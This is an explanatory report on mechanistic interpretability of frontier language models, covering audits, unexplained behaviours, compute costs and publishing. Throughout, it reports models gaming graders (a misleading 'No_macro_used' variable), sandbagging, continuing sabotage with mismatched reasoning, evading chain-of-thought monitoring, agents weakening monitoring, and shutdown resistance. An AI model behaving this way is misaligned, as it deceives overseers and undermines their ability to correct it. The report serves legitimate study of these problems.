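In the pre-release audits of Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, the internal evidence mostly helped explain behaviour that researchers had already noticed. The clearest success involved early versions of Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one transcript, the user mentioned vodka and the model switched to Russian. The NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the user mentioned vodka, as if the model had already inferred that the user was not really an English speaker. In five such transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions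 repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and almost never mentioned any other.

This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples might pair a prompt translated into English with an answer left in its original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. An automatic check for prompts and answers in different languages would also have caught them, but someone has to think of running it first, and here the idea of a mismatch came from the NLA.

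In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer is 491 and a rigged calculator that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, which could look like concealment to someone reading only the transcript. The NLA descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on its own answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, and the researchers took this as a sign that it had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the account of how the model reached its answer. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active on the original problem, and they outweighed the feature for the tool's 492. There is no comparable check on the researchers' interpretation of the model's intentions.

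The same weakness affects the most striking example from Mythos Preview. The model was told to complete a task without macros but used one anyway, and it set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true at the top of its script. A careful reader of the code could see the contradiction. The NLA's output also included a motive, describing the variable as a trick to mislead whoever graded the task. That is plausible, and it matters a good deal whether it is right, but a claim like this about a model's aims can't be checked against the input.

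In a controlled test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number after a system prompt said that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the NLA descriptions did. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and steered the model with the difference, it gave odd numbers more often than when steered with a random vector. This is better evidence than a description alone, but small changes to the prompt altered the behaviour, which apparently can't be reproduced with the public version of the model.

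The compute these tools need limits how widely auditors can use them. An NLA generates about 500 tokens for every activation, so running one on every token becomes impractical for transcripts longer than about 10,000 tokens, and real audits often involve longer ones. When an NLA was trained for the open-weight Gemma 3 27B, the reinforcement-learning stage alone took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips. The J-lens needs far less compute. Nanda's team built a rough one for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters in about an hour on eight chips. In the Anthropic tests that he reviews, auditing agents did somewhat better with a J-lens than with sparse autoencoders. Compared with NLAs, the J-lens worked about as well in some settings but much worse on language switching and reward hacking. Nanda plans to try it in audits of Google's Gemini models, more to generate hypotheses than to confirm them.

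## Which behaviours of frontier models remain unexplained?

Most of what people use frontier models for has no mechanistic explanation. Researchers have traced how models produce single tokens, read individual activations and found directions that change behaviour, often in models older or smaller than the best current ones. This work partly explains the five behaviours below.

| Behaviour | Best partial account | Models studied | What is missing |
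|---|---|---|---|
| Long runs with reasoning and tools | graphs of single tokens, readings at chosen moments | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Opus 4.6 | how thousands of steps lead to one decision |
| Reasoning the model doesn't write down | word lists that reveal some intermediate results | Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen 3.6 27B | how the model computes those results |
| Recall of facts | the rough location of the lookup | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Pythia 2.8B | how the weights store a fact |
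| Withholding a correct answer | one refusal feature that diverts attention | Claude 3.5 Haiku | whether newer models underperform in the same way |
| Broad misbehaviour after narrow training | features for a malicious persona | GPT-4o | why training strengthens those features |

### Long runs with tools

A model working as an agent repeatedly writes reasoning, runs a command and reads the result, sometimes for hours. When a run goes wrong, investigators want to know why the model took a particular step. The answer may depend on an instruction from thousands of tokens earlier, an error message, and what the model wrote after reading it.

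The best-traced example of a language model planning is Claude 3.5 Haiku choosing a rhyme, and that plan covers one line of verse. In audits, Anthropic's researchers have read activations from much longer transcripts, but only at selected tokens, and they haven't combined those readings into an account of the mechanism.

The earlier figures for Haiku show roughly how large the problem is. With 235 active features per token, a run of 20,000 tokens contains about 4.7 million feature activations. Explaining why one attention head attended where it did at the last token means comparing 200 features there with 200 at every earlier token, or 40,000 × 20,000 = 800 million pairs. Nearly all of them will be negligible, and a computer can rank them, but somebody still has to work out how the important ones relate to the decision.

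Random sampling also makes behaviour harder to explain. The model usually draws each token at random according to the probabilities it computes, and that token becomes part of the input for the next one, so two runs from the same prompt can diverge. Even with a perfect explanation of one run, we wouldn't know how often the model does the same thing.

Investigators therefore rely heavily on what the model wrote. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research led an inquiry into the July 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admite que GPT-6 Astra reduce la capacidad humana para vigilar* (2026), he said the work would have been much harder without transcripts of the agents' reasoning. Transcripts don't always explain the behaviour, though. Smartmania's *Agent OpenAI vyhodil z kódu bezpečnostní monitoring* reports that OpenAI has no satisfactory explanation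 yet for two incidents in October 2026 in which its agents weakened the monitoring of models.

### Reasoning that never appears in writing

A model's *chain of thought* is the text it writes while working towards an answer. A model can also reason without writing out the steps, because each token passes through many layers and later layers can build on the results of earlier ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this when it worked out 3² − 2 while copying an unrelated sentence. Writing down intermediate results lets a model reason for more steps, because it can read those results and continue from them. A model that can do more of its reasoning before it writes a token needs to include less of it in the text.

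Evidence that this is happening comes from three kinds of measurement, which people often run together.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, cites the finding in Anthropic's system card that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much more capable than earlier Claude models at solving problems without verbalising its reasoning. This is a measure of ability, not of how often the model leaves out something important in ordinary use or whether it conceals anything deliberately.

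OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) defines *monitorability* as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought scored substantially lower on this measure than those of earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol's. The score depends partly on the monitor and the task. For example, a monitor that can see an agent's actions can catch it deleting a database even if its chain of thought is empty.

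The most quoted figures for Astra measure *controllability*, a model's ability to change its chain of thought when told to. OpenAI tested this on more than 13,000 tasks, according to Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'*. With reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking followed such instructions only 1.7% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1%, while Astra's rate was 60.9%. This shows that Astra could often reshape its reasoning if something prompted it to, not that it hides its reasoning 60.9% of the time.

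Other tests suggest that it sometimes does. Telling Astra that OpenAI was monitoring its chain of thought made it write less in one evaluation. Some successful simulated attacks at the highest reasoning settings contained only tool calls and no chain of thought. But Bensinger (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches Astra, its most advanced AI model yet* that the model can't yet consistently obscure its methods on more complicated problems. We would expect this if models still need to write down their steps to solve hard problems.

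OpenAI had recently found that models' reasoning was generally easy to monitor. But according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the newer GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. Monitors that see the model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape.

Claude has shown a similar gap between words and actions. Researchers placed Claude Mythos Preview partway through a run that already contained small acts of sabotage against a research project. An early version actively continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, against 3% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*. When Mythos Preview continued, its visible reasoning did not match its actions 65% of the time, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6, according to monkfrom.earth's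 *claude mythos system card*. Multiplying the two rates gives sabotage with mismatched reasoning in about 5% to 8% of all cases for Mythos Preview, depending on the version, and 0.15% for Opus 4.6. The set-up invites sabotage, so these rates can't be applied to ordinary work.

Part of the change may come from the models' design. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that Astra uses "recurrent depth". Such a model passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes a token, which gives it more steps of unwritten reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report confused, but Infobae notes that he didn't deny that the model uses greater depth. If the report is right, anyone tracing Astra's reasoning would have to follow every pass through the repeated layers.

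Interpretability can recover some of what the text leaves out, for example with the word lists of the Jacobian lens. The original lens averages over many token positions, some of which contribute mostly noise. In October 2026, Anthropic published an improved version, the "J++ lens" (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, *Circuits Updates*), which groups similar activations, averages each group separately, and uses learned weights to mostly discard the groups with poor readings. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it reveals intermediate steps more reliably, though they present the results as informal. Even when the lens lists "nine" and then "seven", the list doesn't explain how the model got from one to the other.

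Researchers can detect when a model represents that it is being tested without saying so, but they can't explain where that representation comes from. *claude mythos preview hides its reasoning*, by akulakov, reports that this happened in about 29% of Mythos Preview's test sessions. Mythos 5.2 says it may be in a test more often than any other recent Claude model except Fable 5.2, which shares its underlying model. Anthropic believes this makes real-world behaviour harder to predict, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Nobody has published an account of which features of a prompt produce the representation, or how it then alters the model's choices over a long run.

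### Recall of facts

The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer about Dallas doesn't show how the model knows that Dallas is in Texas.

The most detailed work on that step used much smaller open-weight models. In 2022, Meng, Bau and colleagues gave GPT-2 XL prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", for which the correct completion is "Seattle". They added noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle" so that the model no longer predicted "Seattle", then restored the original activations at one layer and token at a time. Restoring them in the middle layers, at the last token of the name, often brought the correct prediction back, and the MLPs in those layers seemed to matter most.

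In 2023, Geva and colleagues traced more of the steps by which GPT-2 XL and GPT-J recall a fact. Early layers add many facts about the subject to the last token of its name. Information about what the question asks for moves to the end of the sentence, and attention heads in later layers then pick out the relevant fact.

In 2023, Hase and colleagues edited facts at different layers of GPT-J and found that the layers where tracing located a fact didn't predict which layers were best to edit. Those middle MLPs may therefore pass the fact along rather than store it, since tracing can give similar results in both cases.

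Explaining how the weights store the fact is harder still. Also in 2023, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia 2.8B retrieves the sport an athlete plays. They narrowed the lookup down to a few early MLPs but couldn't explain how the neurons carried it out. Nobody can work out an athlete's sport from the letters of their name, so the shortest description of the mechanism may be close to a list of athletes and their sports.

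Models also don't seem to keep a single record of what is true. Jeffrey's *AI researchers are now studying LLMs as if they were living organisms* describes an Anthropic experiment in which a model used different mechanisms for "bananas are yellow" and "bananas are red", rather than checking both against the same representation. This may be one reason models contradict themselves. An explanation of how a model recalls a fact therefore might not explain how it judges a claim about that fact.

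### Withholding a correct answer

Claude 3.5 Haiku sometimes gets a question wrong because the user has announced a harmful purpose. Goel and colleagues studied this in November 2025 with 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. Haiku answered all of them correctly when they were asked plainly, but its accuracy fell to 48.1% when a statement of harmful intent came first.

They traced much of the fall in accuracy to attention. Features that detect harm in the prompt interact with a refusal feature at the token where the model answers, which makes certain attention heads attend less to the correct option. Suppressing this one refusal feature brought accuracy back to 93%.

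Guessing between two options would give 50%, so 48.1% is roughly what we'd expect if the model had lost access to the correct answer. A model that reliably chose the wrong letter to thwart the user would score close to zero. We can't rule out a mixture of the two from the overall score, but the score fits the mechanism that Goel and colleagues describe.

This is one of the more complete accounts of a safety-relevant behaviour in a production model, though it covers only the choice between two letters. OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra found examples of *sandbagging* (deliberately underperforming in an evaluation) and of reasoning about how to undermine the assessment. No published circuit explains how a model sandbags on a long coding task, where it can make a series of slightly poor decisions that could each pass for an honest mistake.

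### Narrow training, broad change

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then misbehaved on subjects unrelated to code, which the researchers called *emergent misalignment*. On a selected set of open-ended questions, it gave misaligned answers, such as praise for AI ruling over humans, about 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original GPT-4o.

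In one control, the user in each example asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and training on these examples did not produce the broad misbehaviour. The code was the same, so it can't have caused the misbehaviour by itself. The model must have learned from what supplying the code without a warning implied about the assistant.

OpenAI followed this up in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). Its researchers used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in GPT-4o that had become more active after the narrow training. One of them, which they labelled a "toxic persona", responded to the speech of morally questionable characters in ordinary text. Steering the original model towards this feature produced misaligned answers, and steering the fine-tuned model away from it reduced them. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples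 restored good behaviour.

Jeffrey adds that the narrow training increased activity linked to several kinds of undesirable behaviour, and that some models became sarcastic as well as toxic. So the single feature is probably not the whole mechanism.

The most likely explanation is that the model formed representations of many kinds of character while learning to predict text, and that further training made the model itself slightly more like a malicious one. This shift improves its predictions on all 6,000 examples at once, and may be an easier change for training to make than adding a separate rule about insecure code. This explanation would also account for why a few hundred examples can undo the shift.

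But researchers found the features after training had damaged the model, and finding a direction that controls a behaviour doesn't explain why training strengthened that direction. The account also doesn't explain why the rate is 20% rather than 2% or 90%, or let researchers predict what a new dataset will do to a model. Lindsey lists predicting how training will shape a model's alignment among the things that safety work now needs from interpretability.

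### Models made of experts

The design of some large models makes all of this harder. In a *mixture-of-experts* model, such as DeepSeek-V3, a small network called a router scores a layer's experts for each token and uses only the best few:

output = r₁E₁(x) + r₂E₂(x) + … + r_kE_k(x)

Here E₁ to E_k are the chosen experts, x is the token's vector, and each r is the weight the router gives to an expert. DeepSeek-V3 chooses eight of 256 experts in each such layer, plus one that it always uses. There are about 400 trillion ways to choose eight from 256, although the model's routing rules allow fewer.

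An explanation then has to cover how experts are chosen as well as what they compute. If researchers hold the routing fixed while tracing a prompt, they can see what an expert contributed but not why the model used it, as with frozen attention patterns. Interventions also become less predictable, because a small change to x can switch the router from one expert to another and abruptly change the output.

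Gathering evidence also takes longer, because each of the 256 experts processes only one token in 32 if the router spreads its choices evenly. Researchers then need 32 times as much text to observe an expert as often as they would an ordinary MLP.

The individual parts can still be interpreted, and Tigges and colleagues had considerable success with the neurons inside the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Outsiders often can't tell whether the problem arises in a closed model, since companies may keep the design secret. *Behold Mythos! Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5* lists the architecture and parameter count of both models as undisclosed.

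### The hours needed to explain one run

When Anthropic announced circuit tracing in March 2025, it estimated that understanding the circuits for a single prompt took a few hours of human effort, even if the prompt was only tens of words long. A graph usually explains one output token. If "a few" means three, and an agent writes 20,000 tokens in a run, the total is

20,000 tokens × 3 hours = 60,000 hours

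One person working 2,000 hours a year would need 30 years. At two hours per token it would take 20 years, and at five hours it would take 50.

The 60,000-hour total is crude and too low, because it relies on an estimate for short prompts, while a token near the end of the run may depend on thousands of earlier ones. If only about a quarter of the attempts succeeded, as with Haiku, those hours would yield explanations for 5,000 tokens and leave 15,000 unexplained.

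This estimate is too high because many tokens share mechanisms, and nobody needs a separate explanation for every bracket and comma. An investigator might care about only 20 tokens, which would take 60 hours. But it is hard to know which 20 to study, because if a model formed a plan well before it acted, the decisive computation may occur at a token that looks routine.

### How much of the work can agents do?

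Labelling is the easiest part to automate. Researchers need to label a feature or neuron only once and can reuse the label on every prompt, but each prompt's graph has new connections to interpret and requires new experiments. If labelling took half of the three hours, eliminating that time would reduce the 30 years to 15.

The labels are improving but still unreliable. Tigges and colleagues tested descriptions written by agents and found that they predicted a neuron's strong activations fairly well. But in the May 2026 ranking test, Claude Opus 4.7 struggled to tell similar features apart.

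Even a low rate of labelling errors adds up across a graph. Suppose an agent labels each part correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. A graph with 55 parts, like the pruned one for an acronym, then has about a 6% chance of having every label correct (0.95⁵⁵ ≈ 0.06). Not every mistake would change the overall explanation, but a person would have to check which ones do.

Agents have done better at finding one important fact than at explaining a whole computation. The auditing agent of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced a good deal of human work, but it was looking for a planted answer and didn't have to trace how the model produced each odd behaviour.

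An agent that used a natural language autoencoder to describe one layer at every token of a 20,000-token run would produce about 10 million tokens of text, which a person or another model would have to read.

Human checking may therefore become the most time-consuming step. If agents did all the tracing and a person spent six minutes checking each token's explanation, one run would still take 2,000 hours, or a working year. Finishing in a week would mean checking only about one token in 50 and trusting the agents on the rest.

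## What resources do company and academic teams have?

Frontier developers have full access to their own closed models, including the training data and the versions saved during training. They also have far more compute than most outsiders. But outsiders can now download models only a few months behind the best closed ones, and run experiments on some large models for free. For university groups, the main obstacle is often the cost and engineering needed to study such large models.

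### What a full set of dictionaries costs

Probes and steering vectors take little compute to make. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can take a great deal, because they learn from the activations of billions of tokens. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes the compute required in detail. The team at Google DeepMind trained SAEs at three places in every layer of two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and in a few layers of a larger one. The release contains more than 2,000 SAEs, counting versions with different levels of sparsity.

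A single one is affordable. To train an SAE with 131,000 features, the team used 8 billion tokens in batches of 4,096, and each batch took 45 milliseconds on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips:

8,000,000,000 / 4,096 × 0.045 seconds ≈ 24 hours

The cost comes from doing this at so many places in the model and from the volume of data. One activation vector from the 9-billion-parameter model takes up about 14 kilobytes, so 8 billion of them from one place fill about 100 tebibytes (a tebibyte is 1.1 trillion bytes). The project saved about 20,000 tebibytes in all. Even so, Lieberum and colleagues calculated that storing activations for 10 to 100 days typically costs at most a tenth as much as recomputing them once. A team without that much fast disk space has to pay to recompute activations or train fewer SAEs.

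The project used over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, which Google DeepMind (2024) also puts at about 15% of the compute that trained Gemma 2 9B. GPT-3's training took roughly 3 × 10²³ operations, so the project used at least 6 × 10²². One A100, a common research chip, would need about 16 years to do this at 40% of its top speed. The amount is small for a frontier developer. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, estimates that GPT-5's training took about a thousand times as much, though it calls that estimate speculative.

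Google DeepMind (2025) reports storing about 110 petabytes for Gemma Scope 2, nearly five times as much as for the first Gemma Scope. The release includes cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write to every later layer. The number of parameters therefore grows with the square of the number of layers, as does the computation in a simple implementation. The team wrote more efficient code that made the computation grow roughly in line with the number of layers, and saved time by starting from already trained single-layer dictionaries. Even so, it trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million and 1 billion parameters.

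*On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) is an example of research on a small budget. Its language-model experiments used one A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory, and training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) took about 24 hours. Its toy models took half an hour on a cheaper chip. Many university groups could match these resources, which are enough to test an idea about how SAEs behave but not to cover every layer of a large model.

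### One layer of a trillion-parameter model

Goodfire has shown that a company much smaller than Google can work on a very large model. Kimi K2 Thinking, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in November 2025, has about a trillion parameters, over 100 times as many as Gemma 2 9B. Goodfire's undated post *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* describes collecting activations from one layer of the model for 3 billion tokens. With a naive approach running at 100 tokens per second, this would have taken nearly a year.

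Companies that serve models to users already have much faster software for running them, but it makes activations hard to collect. It joins texts from different requests into one long sequence, cuts long texts into chunks, and splits the model's matrices across eight chips. Simply saving the activations could produce fragments with no record of which token each belonged to.

Goodfire modified SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. The modified version reads the residual stream after the eight chips running the model have combined their results. It quickly copies each activation to a spare area of the chip's memory, so the model can keep running while separate processes move the data to disk and label it with its source text and position. Goodfire also prepared all the texts in advance so that the model could process many tokens at once, which is much faster than generating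 them one by one.

With these changes, a machine with eight chips handled 14,000 tokens per second. Ten such machines finished the job in about six hours and produced about 33 terabytes of compressed data. Those 480 chip-hours would cost less than $1,500 at an assumed rental price of $3 per chip-hour, so the engineering was probably harder to obtain than the hardware.

Goodfire then trained an SAE on the activations and used its features to steer the model's chain of thought as the model wrote it. The SAE covered only one of Kimi K2 Thinking's 61 layers, and storing the same amount of data for every layer would take about 2 petabytes. To be as thorough as Gemma Scope, Goodfire would also have to train SAEs at three places in each layer and use more text.

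### People and money

Few people work on mechanistic interpretability. In July 2025, Neel Nanda told the podcaster Rob Wiblin that the field had grown to "a couple of hundred people". By September 2026 every frontier developer had a team studying its own models, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*.

Goodfire gets much of its money from investors. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in that early round, so the company is not entirely separate from the frontier developers. Goodfire's *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced a further $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

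The non-profit Transluce builds open tools for examining models, and EleutherAI, also a non-profit, has trained its own open models, including the Pythia series. Northeastern University leads the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a shared service for experiments on large open-weight models, funded by the US National Science Foundation. *NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) explains how the service works.

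For the frontier developers, the table uses the revenue figure for Anthropic from *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026), a comparison of open and closed models published by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The number of authors on a paper roughly indicates how many people a project involves, but not how many work on it full-time.

| | Frontier developers | Goodfire | Universities and other small groups |
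|---|---|---|---|
| Models they can examine | their own closed models, including an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5; Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026 | open-weight models of up to about a trillion parameters; Goodfire, undated | open-weight models, but not GPT-4 or Claude; Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 2024 |
| Compute for one project | over 20% of GPT-3's training compute; Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | 80 chips for about six hours, to collect activations; Goodfire, undated | one A100 for about a day per SAE; *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, 2025 |
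| Authors on one paper | 10; Lieberum and colleagues, 2024 | 5; Tigges and colleagues, 2026 | 20; Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, 2024 |
| Money | annualised revenue above $65 billion for the whole of Anthropic; Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | $209 million raised in total; Torrence, February 2026 | $9 million grant for NDIF; NSF, undated |

These sums aren't directly comparable. Anthropic's revenue has to pay for everything the company does, and interpretability is a small part of that. Goodfire has raised about 23 times the amount of the NDIF grant, but it also has to run a business with that money. The grant supports a service that researchers at many institutions can use.

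### Running experiments on shared hardware

Very large models are hard to study even for researchers who can download them. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give the example of a model with 530 billion parameters, which needs about a terabyte of memory. Researchers have to split such a model over many chips in several machines and make their experiments work across them.

NDIF keeps large models loaded on a computing cluster so that researchers don't have to load them themselves. Researchers write experiments in NNsight, an open-source extension of the PyTorch programming library. In one example, the researcher gives Llama-3.1-8B the words "The truth is the" and sets the values of three neurons in one layer to 10 at the last token. This reverses the meaning of the model's answer, for instance from "truth" to "lie".

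The researcher's computer needs only an outline of the model's structure, not its weights. NNsight records the researcher's instructions as an *intervention graph* instead of running them immediately. The graph lists the activations to read, the calculations to do with them, and where to put the results back into the model. Setting `remote=True` sends the graph to NDIF's server, which runs the model with these changes and returns only the values the researcher asked to save. Patching, probing, steering and experiments that need gradients all work this way.

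Several people can share one copy of a model because each person's changes apply only to their own run. Anthropic's internal system, Garçon, gives researchers similar access to large models, but each user needs a separate copy, which costs more. In Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues' tests, sending an experiment to the server added a roughly constant delay, while loading a model oneself took longer for larger models. The server was faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

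Access to NDIF is free with a registered key. NDIF has hosted several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 models. The largest model listed in its *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* is Llama-3.1-405B, from 2024. Researchers can also ask NDIF to load other models, including checkpoints (versions saved during training), but closed models are not available. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues argue that companies could offer the same kind of access without giving away their weights, and encourage them to do so.

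Neuronpedia, a website where people can look up features that someone else has already trained and labelled, requires even less from its users. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) has an introductory demo there for Gemma 2 2B. Users can turn features up or down in a browser and see how the model's answer changes. The site also displays circuit-tracing graphs made with Gemma Scope 2. The site is a good place to start an investigation, but a researcher who wants to change something that has no ready-made feature needs a tool like NNsight.

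Published SAEs save outsiders most of the work, since testing an SAE takes far less data than training one. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) evaluates SAEs from four releases, for Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama and Qwen models, using at most 150,000 activations for each. Lieberum and colleagues trained each of their SAEs on at least 4 billion. But outsiders depend on the developers' choices, which they may not know. The developers of the Qwen SAEs left out unusually large activations without specifying the cut-off, so the 2026 paper tests three.

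### Can outsiders study frontier-scale models?

Academic teams can get very large open models, but running them is difficult. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, a technology investor who writes about open models. At two bytes per parameter, its weights alone would fill 5.6 terabytes, the memory of 70 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Compressing them to half a byte per parameter would reduce that to about 18 chips, which is still a lot for one research group.

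Open models are also fairly close to closed ones in ability. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. It based this on its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. The average gap on the index was 8 points, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

Four months may be too low. *How far behind are open models* argues that public benchmarks underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. If the same correction applied here, the gap would be seven or eight months. Two later Epoch AI measurements, listed in *Open-weight models*, are also longer than four months, at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly. The newsletter Interconnects adds that the standard tests use simple set-ups instead of the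 coding tools that developers train their models to work with, so the estimates leave out part of how people use these models.

For mechanistic research, though, even an eight-month lag matters less than it seems, because outsiders can already download models much more capable than the one Anthropic has explained best. That model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, is the subject of the most detailed published case studies of a production model and scores about 128 on Epoch's index. The open-weight Kimi K2.6 scores about 152, and the 24-point difference is three times the average gap between open and closed models. Nobody has explained these more capable open models in comparable detail.

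Most published research doesn't use such models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and recorded the largest open-weight model in each. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% used models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test on which guessing gives 25%. More capable open models were available for part of that time. *NDIF*, a 2026 conference abstract about the service, still attributes the focus on small models to limited computing power. Computing power is surely part of the reason, but small models are also easier to analyse completely, and a researcher developing a new method may prefer one.

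Some useful research on capable models doesn't require access to their activations. Nanda described to Wiblin a case where a model seemed to resist being shut down. A colleague read the model's chain of thought and found confusion about which instruction mattered more. When the prompt specified that allowing the shutdown was more important than finishing the task, the resistance disappeared. Nanda said that anyone could do this kind of research with a good open reasoning model. It doesn't replace a mechanistic account, but teams with little compute can still do it.

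Outsiders can study open models that are as large as frontier systems and only slightly less capable. They can't study the closed models that companies serve, and studying an open model such as Kimi cannot reveal whether Claude has a hidden objective.

### What open weights leave out

A company that publishes a model's weights usually keeps the training data and most or all of the checkpoints private. Outside researchers can study what the finished model does, but they have much less evidence about how training produced that behaviour.

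In the audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's researchers could confirm their explanation for the model's unexpected language switches by searching the training examples. An outsider with only the weights would have had a plausible explanation but no way to confirm it directly.

Checkpoints saved throughout training let researchers test when a feature formed. If a researcher found a feature for deception in a finished model, they could check whether it appeared while the model was learning to predict ordinary text or only after it began learning to complete tasks for users. Testing Cammarata's claim that neurons branch out from one meaning to related ones also requires watching them change during training, because the final weights show only the result.

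A few developers do publish all of this. EleutherAI released 154 checkpoints for each of its Pythia models, along with the order of their training data. The non-profit Ai2 also releases data and checkpoints for its Olmo models. But these models are much smaller than the leading open-weight ones. The largest Pythia model has 12 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that took about 2 × 10²² operations, roughly 1/200 of Epoch's estimate for Kimi K2 Thinking. Researchers outside the companies can therefore study a capable model or follow a model's whole training history, but rarely both for the same model.

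## Who publishes what, and can outsiders check it?

Most of what is known about how production models work internally comes from the companies that own them. They usually publish it on their own websites, without formal peer review. Outsiders can repeat the methods on open-weight models, and several groups did this with Anthropic's circuit tracing within five months of its publication. Their work supports the method, but it can't confirm what Anthropic found in Claude.

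### Where the work appears

Anthropic's interpretability team publishes mainly on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread. The team would previously have submitted such work to Distill, a peer-reviewed online journal known for interactive articles, but Distill had gone on hiatus, so Anthropic set up its own site. Readers can click through an attribution graph there, which they couldn't do in an ordinary PDF, but no outside editor decides whether the evidence supports the claims.

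The site also has exercises, rough video talks and the informal *Circuits Updates*. The updates include early results that the team expects to develop and minor points that it says it is unlikely to write a paper about, so an update may remain the only record of a finding. The team released the improved J++ lens in one of these updates.

Anthropic sometimes arranges a kind of review. For example, it invited commentaries on the Jacobian lens, and Neel Nanda's included a partial replication. That is more scrutiny than many conference papers get, although Anthropic chose the commentators.

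Google DeepMind publishes through both academic and informal channels. ML Anthology's *Nanda, Neel*, a list of his publications, includes a paper on an improved type of sparse autoencoder that appeared in 2024 at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML and at the main NeurIPS conference. The team published its negative results on sparse autoencoders in a forum post, and these had at least as much influence on the debate.

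OpenAI publishes papers, reports on its own website, and system cards. With its study of GPT-4's features, it released code and dictionaries for the much older GPT-2, but not the GPT-4 dictionary.

| Channel | Formal peer review | What outsiders often get | What stays private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer Circuits Thread | no | detailed methods, interactive figures, sometimes code | Claude's weights and the dictionaries trained on them |
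| Google DeepMind's forum posts | no | results on Gemma models that anyone can download | Gemini's weights |
| OpenAI's reports and system cards | no | test results, sometimes code and small models | weights and dictionaries of its closed models |
| Conference and workshop papers | yes, usually lighter for workshops | code, and experiments on open-weight models | depends on the authors |

This field mixes reviewed and unreviewed work, so Barez and colleagues colour the representative citations in their survey's overview by publication status. Reviewers seldom rerun experiments, so a peer-reviewed result may not have been replicated. Replication can take a lot of work even when the code is public. *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce a study of how GPT-2 Small and Pythia 6.9B handle facts that contradict their prompts. The study's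 public code was spread over several branches, and many scripts needed significant changes before they would run. The researchers repaired the code and extended the tests to Llama 3.1 8B, which they could do only because all three models are open.

Outsiders can make some checks using only the published text. *Position* (2026) audited ten interpretability papers for whether they disclose the assumptions behind their causal claims. Two were Anthropic's, one on Claude 3 Sonnet and one on a one-layer model, and both received the same grades as a 2023 paper on automatic circuit discovery by Conmy and colleagues. The evidence for each grade is public, so readers can dispute the grades. An audit like this can show that a conclusion doesn't follow from the reported experiments, but not whether the experiments would replicate.

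### Nobody has a good count

No published count of mechanistic interpretability papers appears to separate company work from academic work, or studies of production models from studies of open ones. The available counts each measure something different.

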